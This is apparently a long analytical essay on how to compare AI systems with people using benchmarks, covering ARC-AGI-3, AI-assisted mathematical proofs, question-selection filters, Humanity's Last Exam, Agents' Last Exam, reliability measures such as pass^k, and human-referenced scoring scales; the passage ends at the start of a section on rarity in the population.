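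The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, which limits how much a developer can gain from practising on the public set. But developers could also have made up thousands of other games and practised on those. Better general reasoning, better preparation or both could explain the rise in scores, and we can't determine how much each contributed from ARC results alone.

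### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are useful additional evidence, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%.

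Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits the 372 papers with "clever new ideas". djbinder goes further in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) and calls frontier AI systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems.

The most famous example came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files and found no errors or unproved assumptions.

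Alpöge says he supplied the starting strategy. Two ideas had worked well together in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then went well beyond him, with steps that astonished him. The argument is based on a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, and it draws on a huge amount of existing mathematics.

I think the proof took both novel reasoning and broad knowledge. Few people, if any, know all the mathematics that went into it, and a model with narrower knowledge would probably have failed. But every number theorist had access to the published results, and they had not settled the question. Someone still had to find the combination that worked. If we refused to call that reasoning because the results already existed, we would have to say the same of most human mathematics.

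It is harder to say how much credit the AI deserves. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, which fits Alpöge's account. OpenAI's release is less informative on this point because it includes the prompts the company used for only ten of the proofs.

Open problems, like graduate-level exam questions, are a poor way to compare AI with a typical person, who doesn't know enough mathematics to attempt them. The ARC games are better for this because they require hardly any knowledge.

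Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in spring 2026 that AI reasoning works in fields where the model has enough knowledge and can get an exact check of its answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the proofs fit that argument. They don't show that a model would reason equally well about a family quarrel or a failing business, where no program can check the answer.

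### Is AI still weak at novel reasoning?

It is no longer accurate to describe the leading models as generally weak at reasoning about new problems. They can work out the rules of private games they have not seen before, using fewer actions than the median person who completes the same level. They have also solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Practice on similar material may partly explain their performance on the games, but they could not have recalled solutions to the mathematical problems, because there were none to recall.

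The description still fits many smaller models. For example, Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

A narrower version of the claim may also be true of the leading models. A model that does well on games it has never seen could still do badly on a kind of task its developers have never prepared it for. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored below 1%, and developers needed more than five months and several new models to reach 99.9%. The people in San Francisco had never seen the format either, and their successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

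Low scores at launch are not very strong evidence of this, however. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the designers want each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so they look for tasks that current models fail. Models might have scored much higher on a new format that nobody had chosen for being hard for them.

ARC-AGI-4 may provide better evidence. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release it in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite way to win, but many new problems outside the test have neither. We don't yet know how the leading models compare with a typical person on such problems, so an evaluator should record the score as missing, not low.

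## Checking whether the test questions are representative

Early scores on the ARC puzzles were low partly because of how the designers chose the tasks, and the choice of items matters for every other test too. A score supports a claim about a range of tasks only if the items reflect that range. This property is called representativeness, and it is separate from construct validity. A test with only long division questions measures arithmetic, but it is a bad sample of the sums people do in a shop or a kitchen.

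Pollsters can get a representative sample by drawing names at random from a list of voters. There is no such list of everything a person can do, and people would disagree about how to write one, such as whether to count consoling a friend as one task or hundreds. An evaluator therefore has to choose a narrower range of tasks, find a way to sample from it, and state that range with the conclusion.

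### Choosing a range of tasks

| Range of tasks | How to sample it | What gets little or no weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | Diaries and surveys of how people spend their days | Rare tasks on which a lot depends |
| Paid work, by hours | Employment figures and lists of what each job involves | Housework, child care and other unpaid work |
| Paid work, by wages | The same, with each hour multiplied by its pay | Badly paid work |
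| School subjects | Syllabuses and past exams | Practical and social skills |
| Human abilities | A set number of items for each ability | How often life calls for each ability |

Sampling tasks by hours worked, by wages paid or from school subjects leads to very different tests. If a lawyer earns $100 an hour and a care worker $20, an hour of legal work counts the same as an hour of care when we sample by hours, and five times as much when we sample by wages. School subjects are the easiest to sample because syllabuses already list the material, but most adults seldom use that material.

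Everyday tasks are the best match for a question about typical people, but they are also the hardest to sample. *ShellBench* (2026) comes closer than most, with tasks based on real requests that users made in a personal context. But people probably ask an AI for help mainly with things they expect it can do, so their requests are a biased sample of what they do in their lives. For example, someone who spends an hour settling a quarrel between her children is unlikely to ask an AI for help with it.

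Much of everyday life also consists of physical tasks, such as washing dishes, that a language model cannot do. It would be fair to test only tasks that a person could do through a screen, a keyboard and a microphone, as long as the conclusion includes that limit.

### How selection can decide the result

Choosing a range is not enough, because evaluators rarely keep every question they collect. Suppose an AI answers 98% of 1,000 everyday questions correctly and a person answers 95%, and their errors are independent. On average, the results will look like this:

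| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 931 | 49 |
| **AI wrong** | 19 | 1 |

The AI is ahead by 30 questions. Suppose the evaluator wants questions that are "easy for people and hard for AI" and keeps only the 19 that the AI failed and the person passed. The AI then scores 0% and the person 100%. The opposite filter keeps 49 questions and reverses these scores. Both sets consist of real everyday questions with correct answers, but neither can be used to tell who is better at everyday questions, because the filter fixes the scores in advance. If the errors were not independent, the sets would be larger or smaller, but the scores would be the same.

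The filter can also exaggerate later progress. Suppose a second model also scores 98% on the full set, but its errors are unrelated to the first model's. It would get about 98% of the 19 questions right. Anyone who saw only those 19 would report a rise from 0% to 98%, although the second model is no better than the first. Real models share many weaknesses, so the rise would be smaller, but this effect probably explains some of the improvement in scores soon after a deliberately hard test comes out.

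### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test built with such a filter is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older test of academic subjects, so MMLU was no longer informative about the best of them. The new exam had 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives examples, such as translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the paired tendons that a particular hummingbird bone supports.

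According to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's organisers removed any question that an AI answered correctly during testing. Models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored poorly at launch because of this filter, so their low scores were not evidence that AI was weak at academic questions as a whole.

The questions were even less useful for comparing AI with a typical person. Neuroscience News's claim that "humans excel" at the exam is true only of nearly 1,000 specialists taken together, each answering questions from their own field. A typical adult can't read Palmyrene and would probably score close to zero.

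Scores have risen a lot since then. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions.

| Model (October 2026) | HLE-Diamond | Reasoning half | Knowledge half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |

The filter also makes these scores an unsafe basis for rejecting the popular view that AI knows everything but reasons poorly. A knowledge question could get into the exam only if the models of the time did not know the answer, so the remaining questions cover very obscure facts. Since those models started near zero on both kinds of question, the present scores are better understood as a rough measure of change. They suggest that models have gained more in reasoning than in obscure knowledge since the organisers chose the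 questions.

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also raises the share with **wrong answer keys**. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 90% of the sound ones. The filter removes 882 of the 980 sound questions and leaves 98. It removes none of the 20 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly gets marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 17%, and a student who answered every question correctly would score only 83%.

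Reviewers evidently catch only some of these errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, which found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible official answers. The paper that introduced the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports similar problems beyond this exam. Experts audited six leading physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, such as wrong solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the questions on every benchmark in at least one of four attempts, so the published scores had considerably understated its ability in physics.

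### What deliberately hard questions are good for

Test designers have two good reasons to look for questions that models fail. The first is to find weaknesses efficiently. If a model fails one everyday question in 50, a developer who wants to fix it would have to write about 1,000 ordinary questions to collect 20 failures, but far fewer adversarial ones. So *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of work in banking, consulting and law, let its task writers see how leading models handled a draft and then make it harder, and *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) chose its starting questions partly for how surprising it would be if a leading model failed them. The second reason is that a failure that could do serious harm is worth knowing about, however rare it is.

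The other reason is to separate models, since a question that every model gets right doesn't help rank them. For example, CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and tests new models on the remaining 40. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on those and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both also solved the other 30, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set. The short version keeps the same ranking and makes the gap easier to see, for little more than half the cost. It also makes both models look much worse at physics research than the full set would.

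Choosing test questions because AI models fail them is harmless when ranking the models against each other, since they all face the same questions. It is a problem when comparing them with people, unless somebody has also looked for questions that people fail. Adversarial questions show that a weakness exists, but not how often it would matter in ordinary use or whether people have just as many weaknesses elsewhere.

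Filters can also favour the AI. *JobBench* (2026) ran several agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools) on its draft tasks and kept only those where the agents' combined attempts met more than 90% of the grading criteria. The aim was reasonable, since a criterion that no agent meets may be impossible to meet. But the filter also removes feasible tasks that agents can't yet do.

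Evaluators can repair the damage from either kind of filter if they keep records of what they discard. In the example of the 1,000 everyday questions, a reader could work out the original 98% if they knew that the evaluator had thrown out 981 questions and that the AI had answered 980 of those correctly. It is even better to choose the questions before giving them to any model, and to remove only those that experts find faulty without looking at the models' answers.

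### Which kinds of work the benchmarks cover

Even without a filter, test designers tend to write questions about what they know. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) points out that some earlier benchmarks took their tasks from the research team's own computer histories, which biased the tasks towards the needs of computer science academics.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured this bias across 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks. They had a language model match a sample of the tasks to occupations and activities in O\*NET, the American occupational database. People checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about nine in ten. The researchers then compared the results with employment and pay.

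Programming and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of American employment. The neglected fields include some that people do largely on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also cover work activities unevenly. Most tasks involve getting information or working with computers, and very few involve dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job. Wang and colleagues attribute this to designers preferring tasks that are easy to describe and have answers that are easy to check. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, so these benchmarks may well concentrate on the work that AI does best.

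Suppose, for example, that an AI can do 80% of programming tasks and 30% of everything else. On a benchmark that is nine-tenths programming, it scores 75%. If programming is instead weighted at 7.6%, to match its share of employment, the same AI scores 34%. Pollsters make the same kind of correction when too few young people answer the phone. Reweighting requires no new tests if there are already enough good tasks of every kind, but it can't correct for a kind of work that has no tasks at all.

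Coverage figures need care because a benchmark is usually counted as covering a field if it has even one task from it. The figures also depend on how finely work is divided into fields. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which experts compare AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, covers 47.8% of fields by Wang and colleagues' count. Agents' Last Exam uses a different mapping and reports that GDPval covers only 16 of 55 fields, or 29%.

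Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose test tasks by share of GDP or from a list of occupations. They expect most of the early revenue from AI to come from a few fields where the best models are worth their high price, so their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 12%. This selection makes good sense for an investor, but it would be absurd for comparing AI with a typical person, because very few people work in fields like chip design.

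### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), first published in June 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to cover paid work. It groups the occupations in the official American classification into 55 fields, leaving out work that is mainly physical. By the paper's count, 16 major earlier benchmarks together had no tasks in 13 of these fields. The new exam has 1,490 tasks, with at least one in every field, although 323 were still awaiting a final check. About 150 tasks are public.

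Each task comes from a project that a professional had already completed, often over days or weeks. The agent gets a description, the input files and a virtual computer with the software installed, and has up to five hours to produce the finished work. In most cases, a program then compares the result with a hidden reference and gives it a score between 0 and 1. On many tasks, the agent must meet a condition to score above zero. For instance, instructions for a cutting machine get zero if the tool would crash into something, and are otherwise scored on how accurately they would shape the part. An agent passes a task only with a score of 1.

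The table gives pass rates for two of the strongest combinations of model and software from mid-2026, with average scores in brackets.

| Tier | Tasks | What is in it | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Tasks that agents can partly complete | 38.1% (64.7%) | 34.3% (63.4%) |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | At least one task from every field | 22.7% (36.0%) | 20.9% (34.1%) |
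| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest tasks, on which most agents pass none | 0.0% (11.2%) | 0.0% (5.2%) |

The zeros in the bottom row are easy to quote but are the least informative result, because Sun and colleagues describe that tier in terms of the agents' failures. The middle row is much closer to a representative sample, since it has tasks from all 55 fields.

Newer models do much better. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, reports on its *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard that Claude Opus 5.5 passes 38.2% of 147 public tasks and GPT-6 Astra passes 34.2%. The best overall rate in the earlier results, on nearly the same number of tasks, was 24.0%.

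The organisers have since changed the public tasks. On the new set of 122, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first in late November, with a pass rate of 45.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 is at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%, so the change of tasks raised their pass rates by about five and eight points respectively, though chance may explain part of that. Comparing Gemini's 45.9% with the 24.0% from the earlier results would overestimate how much the models had improved.

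A test set can also cover every field but give some too much weight and others too little. The new set has 26 tasks from the physical and life sciences but only two from law and two from education and information, although far more people teach than do scientific research. This balance affects the score because agents do much better in some fields than in others. In the earlier results, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged below 25% on education tasks and roughly 55% to 85% on computational mathematics.

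The selection also favours long projects. Sun and colleagues rejected tasks that take only a few operations, such as applying a colour filter to a video, and tasks without a checkable result, such as designing a game with monsters in it. Real jobs include many tasks of both kinds, so an agent could fail most of the exam and still do a large part of an ordinary day's work, or pass all of it and still be very bad at taking part in a meeting.

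Nobody has reported a human score. The professionals who did the original projects succeeded at every task between them, but a median adult, trained for one or two occupations at most, might pass none. With a pass rate of 46%, AI is therefore well short of the professionals in their own fields, but probably far ahead of a typical person across all the fields.

### What happens when models pass a test

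Developers and testers usually retire a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, two mathematics tests and the original Humanity's Last Exam in its list of "legacy" tests. More will follow, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

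Retiring these tests saves money and keeps attention on what models still can't do. But it also acts as a filter, removing whole tests instead of single questions. Suppose a person scores 80% on each of ten tests, while an AI scores 95% on seven of them and 50% on the other three. The AI's average is slightly higher, at 81.5%. If the evaluator retires the seven tests on which the AI did well, its average drops to 50% against the person's 80%, although neither has changed. If testers repeat this every year, AI will always do badly on the current benchmarks, whatever it has learned in the meantime.

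The leading score on an index such as Artificial Analysis's therefore doesn't measure how far AI is from any fixed standard. That score was 58 when the index's fifth version came out in October 2026, but the company had chosen the new tests partly to leave room for improvement. It also launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale and is the better record of how far they have come.

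When comparing AI with people, evaluators should choose which tests to keep based on the range of tasks the comparison covers. If that range includes school mathematics, a mathematics test belongs in the comparison even after every leading model has passed it. Evaluators can save effort by giving new models a small random sample of the old questions to check whether any ability has got worse. If a test's answers have leaked or its questions turn out to be faulty, they should replace it with one that covers the same tasks at the same range of difficulty.

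## Setting the test conditions and measuring reliability

After choosing the questions, the evaluator has to decide how the AI will take the test. A model's score on the same questions can change a lot with the number of attempts, the time it has to think, the tools it can use and the money available to run it. GPT-6, for example, scored very differently in the two ARC-AGI-3 setups. To compare the AI with people, the evaluator has to state these conditions and give people equivalent ones.

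### Testing the model or the whole system

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared two harnesses, SimpleAgent and OpenHands, using six models and 17 engineering simulation tasks. Five of the six models were more likely to solve a task within three attempts with SimpleAgent, and all six cost less to run with it. But the most reliable combination was Claude Opus 5 with OpenHands, which had a 78.8% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The scores therefore measure the model and harness together.

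Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, partly because its parts may be hard to separate and because the human brain has modules too. *Humanity's First Exam* instead uses single questions without tools, so that the results reflect the model alone. Testing the whole system suits a claim about a product, but to find out whether the model itself can count or remember, the evaluator has to remove any tool that would do so for it.

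When the AI keeps its tools, the nearest human equivalent isn't always obvious.

| What the AI can do | What a person should get | What the test no longer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Run programs | A calculator or spreadsheet | Mental arithmetic |
| Search the internet | A search engine without AI answers | Knowledge |
| Look back at everything in its input | The written question, pen and paper | Memory |

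Giving a typical adult the same programming language as the AI system would be nominally equal treatment, but most adults couldn't use it. People who are allowed to search should not be able to consult a chatbot, because the evaluator would then be comparing one AI system with another operated by a person. In a memory test, neither side should keep its notes. For a model, this means asking the question in a new conversation.

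### Thinking time and cost

Leading models usually reason at length before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Extra reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. On *Humanity's First Exam*, it improved results far less on visual questions than on text questions. *VIALS* (2026), a test of interpreting life-science images, found that models that cost more or gave longer answers were not consistently more accurate. An evaluator should therefore test several reasoning settings, including the one most people use.

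A fair time limit depends on the task. A self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time to avoid it, but a mathematician can think about a problem for a week. Burnell and colleagues point out that speed matters even without a deadline, because a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

Cost matters less for whether a system is smarter than for whether it is worth using. If failures are easy to spot, and every new attempt has the same chance of success, then

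average cost of a success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

A system that charges $2 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $2.50 per success. One that charges $0.50 and succeeds 40% of the time costs only $1.25 per success, so the less capable system is better value. But the lower price doesn't help on tasks that the cheaper system never solves, or when nobody can tell which attempts failed. A large budget can also raise a score by allowing more attempts, so the evaluator has to fix the number of attempts as well.

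### Success once and success every time

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one minute and a wrong one the next. Researchers use three measures of success. If each try has a chance *p* of succeeding and the tries are independent, the formulas are:

- success on one try (pass@1) = p
- success at least once in k tries (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
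- success in all k tries (pass^k) = p^k

| One try | At least once in 4 | All 4 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41.0% | 2.8% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 61.4% |

The same system can look much more or less capable depending on how success is measured. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores were two to three times as high when an agent needed only one success in three tries as when it had to succeed in all three.

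Whether an AI succeeds in at least one of several attempts is the right measure when something can identify the successful attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics. Success on every attempt matters more when nobody checks the work, such as when an agent issues refunds on its own. A single attempt is the natural starting point for comparing an AI with a typical person, because people normally take a test once.

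In practice, the tries are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A program then checked the company's records, so a message confirming the change was not enough. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of tries. If every try had independently had that chance of success, the model would have completed only 0.03% of the tasks all 20 times. It completed 47.5% of them all 20 times, because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

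Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded on 51.7% of tries. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. On a single try it was 15 points behind Claude Opus 5, but that gap understates the difference in reliability, since Claude could be relied on for more than four times as many tasks.

A low pass^k can mean that a model's answers vary or that it keeps making the same mistake. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about medical records, separates these by reporting how often all the attempts reach the same verdict. If all the attempts agree on 90% of cases and are all correct on 70%, the model gives the same wrong verdict every time on 20% of cases, and asking it again won't expose those mistakes.

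Repeated runs also make it less likely that a lucky result will mislead. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested how well models diagnose the causes of faults. The model Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three runs with one harness, and between 66% and 71% with another, so a single run could have put either harness ahead. Replacing Luna with the stronger model Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points. But the share solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the improvement was mainly in reliability.

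Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that AI agents' overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although their accuracy rose steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled technical faults well, but some were much more sensitive than others to superficial rewording of their instructions. Evaluators therefore have to measure reliability directly, by rewording questions as well as repeating them.

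### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released on 24 November 2026, sets test conditions and measures reliability using questions that most people find easy. It has 544 prompts covering 20 basic skills, and 316 of them include an image. In one example, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

The designers began with seed questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter can let through questions that the models usually get right. If each model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the question would still have a 46% chance of being kept, because a single wrong answer out of 20 is enough. Each seed in the final exam has three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A seed and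 its variations form a family of four prompts, and the exam has 136 families.

Under the strictest measure, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four tries, which makes 16 right answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). DeepMind sampled six answers to each prompt. The usual way to estimate the chance of four correct tries from six answers is to calculate the share of the 15 possible sets of four that are entirely correct. One wrong answer appears in ten of those sets, so it cuts the estimate for that prompt from 100% to 33%.

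DeepMind tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try and scored 100% on the measure that requires only one success in four tries. On the strict measure, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on the strict measure. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the strict measure, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

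Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Within this category, Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% to miscounting objects. However, 58% of the prompts include an image, so a model equally accurate with and without images would still make more than half its mistakes on prompts with images. Allowing for this, the error rate was at least about twice as high on prompts with images as on those with text alone, which is a clear weakness but a less extreme one than the 73% suggests.

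### Whether the errors cluster

If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 answers right 61.4% of the time. The actual result on the strict measure, which covers 16 answers, is 85.8%, so the errors are strongly clustered. Someone who thought the measure covered only four answers would compare 85.8% with an expected 88.5% and wrongly conclude that the errors were nearly independent.

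A rough calculation shows how strongly errors cluster within families. About 3% of the top models' answers are wrong, and all of these errors fall in the families that fail the strict test, which make up 14.2% of families on average. The error rate within those families is about 3 ÷ 14.2, or 21%. If errors were independent, 38.6% of families would fail, and the error rate within them would be about 8%.

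The leading models are thus almost perfect on most families and wrong about one time in five on the rest. Users are better off than if the same number of errors were scattered at random, because they can learn which kinds of question to double-check. Asking again may also help, since the top models can answer questions from even the difficult families correctly some of the time. But a user who needs one of those difficult skills every day will get correct answers much less than 97% of the time.

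### What a person would score under the same rule

The human results cover only single attempts. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters correctly answered each seed question in the final exam, and that the raters averaged 90.8%. The top five models all scored higher on one try, even though the designers had chosen questions that people usually get right and earlier models sometimes got wrong. The comparison is only approximate, because only four raters answered each question and the models also answered the variations.

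Nobody has reported how people do under the 16-answer rule, but we can use the 90.8% to estimate a range. If the raters' errors were independent, they would get all 16 answers right on only 21% of families. That is probably too low, because a person who sees the same question four times will remember the first answer and repeat it. Only the four different prompts would then matter, which raises the figure to 68%. If people find the variations about as hard as the seeds, the figure can't exceed 90.8%, because nobody can get all 16 answers right more often than they get one of them right.

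The top five models average 85.8%, which is inside this range, so their average doesn't show that they are less reliable than people. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is just above the highest figure the raters could have reached, but the margin is too small to establish a lead. Claude Fable 5.2's 73.7% could be better or worse than a typical person's score. The exam shows that models are less dependable on simple questions than their one-try scores suggest, and the same may well be true of people.

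A fair human test would have to stop people from remembering their answers. Each person could answer a different prompt from every family in each of four sessions, several weeks apart, under the same conditions as the AI. The evaluator would count the families in which all four answers were right and score the models on one answer to each of the same four prompts. This would show whether a typical adult is more consistent than the leading models on closely related questions, but it wouldn't measure how often people change their answer to an identical one.

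## Putting scores on a human scale

Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the strict measure of *Humanity's First Exam*, which consists of simple questions, and 45.9% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional projects. Compared with people, it is probably stronger at the projects, because a typical adult might do as well as Gemini on the simple questions but would pass very few of the projects. To see where a system is strong or weak by human standards, the evaluator has to put its scores on a human-referenced scale, on which every point corresponds to a level of human performance.

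### What the numbers on a scale mean

| Type of scale | What we can compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which of two things has more | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Also the sizes of two gaps | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Also how many times more one thing has | Minutes |

Water at 20°C is ten degrees warmer than water at 10°C but not twice as hot, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A 20-minute task, however, takes twice as long as a 10-minute one.

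The number of correct answers on a test is on a ratio scale, but the ability behind it usually isn't. Suppose a mathematics test has ten sums like 7 + 5 and ten calculus problems. A child can go from 25% to 50% by learning to add, but going from 50% to 75% takes years of school. Both gains are 25 points, so the score shows who is better at mathematics but not by how much.

Percentages from different tests can't be ranked against each other directly. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but it is difficult to say how much harder, so there is no obvious way to compare scores on the two. A model that scores 45% on Humanity's Last Exam may know far more than one that scores 80% on MMLU. Giving both tests to the same group of people provides a common reference.

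### Percentiles

A percentile is the share of people who score below the test-taker. It depends only on the order of scores, so it makes no difference how much harder one question is than another. It is also easy to read. A system at the 70th percentile for vocabulary and the 30th for mental rotation is better than a typical person at vocabulary and worse at mental rotation.

However, equal steps in percentiles are not equal steps in ability. If scores follow a bell curve, going from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while going from the 89th to the 99th takes 1.1 standard deviations.

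Percentiles also can't distinguish between scores above the best person's. Suppose the best of 1,000 people can repeat 15 digits. A model that repeats 16 digits and one that repeats 1,600 both outperform the whole sample, so they get the same percentile. That percentile is enough to show that both models are ahead of a typical person, but it hides how unusual the second model's profile is.

Very easy tests cause a different problem. If 90% of adults get full marks, a model with full marks outperforms only 10% of them and ties with the rest. Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage outperformed, which in this case makes a perfect score look worse than average. Evaluators should therefore report ties separately.

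### Standard scores and the jaggedness index

A standard score measures distance from the human average, so it can keep rising after a system has passed the best person. Morris and colleagues calculate it for each test and then apply a cap, C:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

With a cap of C = 3, a model five standard deviations above average gets 3, and one five below gets −3. Without a cap, one extreme strength could outweigh everything else in the profile. The choice of cap is somewhat arbitrary, so Morris and colleagues suggest setting it at the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people, about 2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations above average.

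Their jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the capped scores:

J = √(average of (z′ − average z′)²)

An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every test. For two tests, the index is half the gap between the scores. The paper's worked example is the earlier comparison of two Gemini models on ARC-AGI-1 and the 2025 AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high-school students.

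| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z′ | Gemini 3 Pro | z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | +0.47 |
| Average z′ | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

Between the two models, the average rose and the index fell by about 0.6, because the newer model improved most where the older one was weak.

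The human figures for the AIME come from strong contestants. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were compared with a general sample of adults instead, its AIME score on the human scale might reach the cap of 3. Its average would then rise from 0.49 to 0.99 and its index from 1.50 to 2.01, so the model would seem both more capable and more jagged with the same answers.

The tests also have ceilings. With these human figures, a perfect score is worth 2.50 on the AIME but 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model that never made a mistake would have an index of 0.47, only because the AIME leaves more room above the human average than ARC-AGI-1 does.

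Morris and colleagues assume a bell curve when they convert the scores into percentages of people. For ARC-AGI-1 this can't be quite right, because the curve would put about 6% of people above 100%. Taking percentiles directly from the human results would avoid the assumption.

Standard scores can also make small differences look huge when people are all nearly equally good at something. Suppose adults average 99% on a counting test, with a standard deviation of one point. A model that scores 95% is four standard deviations below average, although it makes only one extra mistake in 25 questions. On a vocabulary test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same four-point gap would be about a quarter of a standard deviation. The standard score shows how unusual the model's result would be for an adult, but not whether the extra mistakes matter.

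An index of 0 describes the average of many people, but hardly anyone has a profile that even. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and follow a bell curve, people's indexes on them will average about 0.4. Roughly one person in 15 would match or exceed Gemini 3 Pro's index of 0.91, but fewer than one in 300 would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. By this measure, the older model was far more uneven than people are, while the newer one was only somewhat unusual. Any published jaggedness index should therefore include the range for individual people.

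### Rarity in the world population

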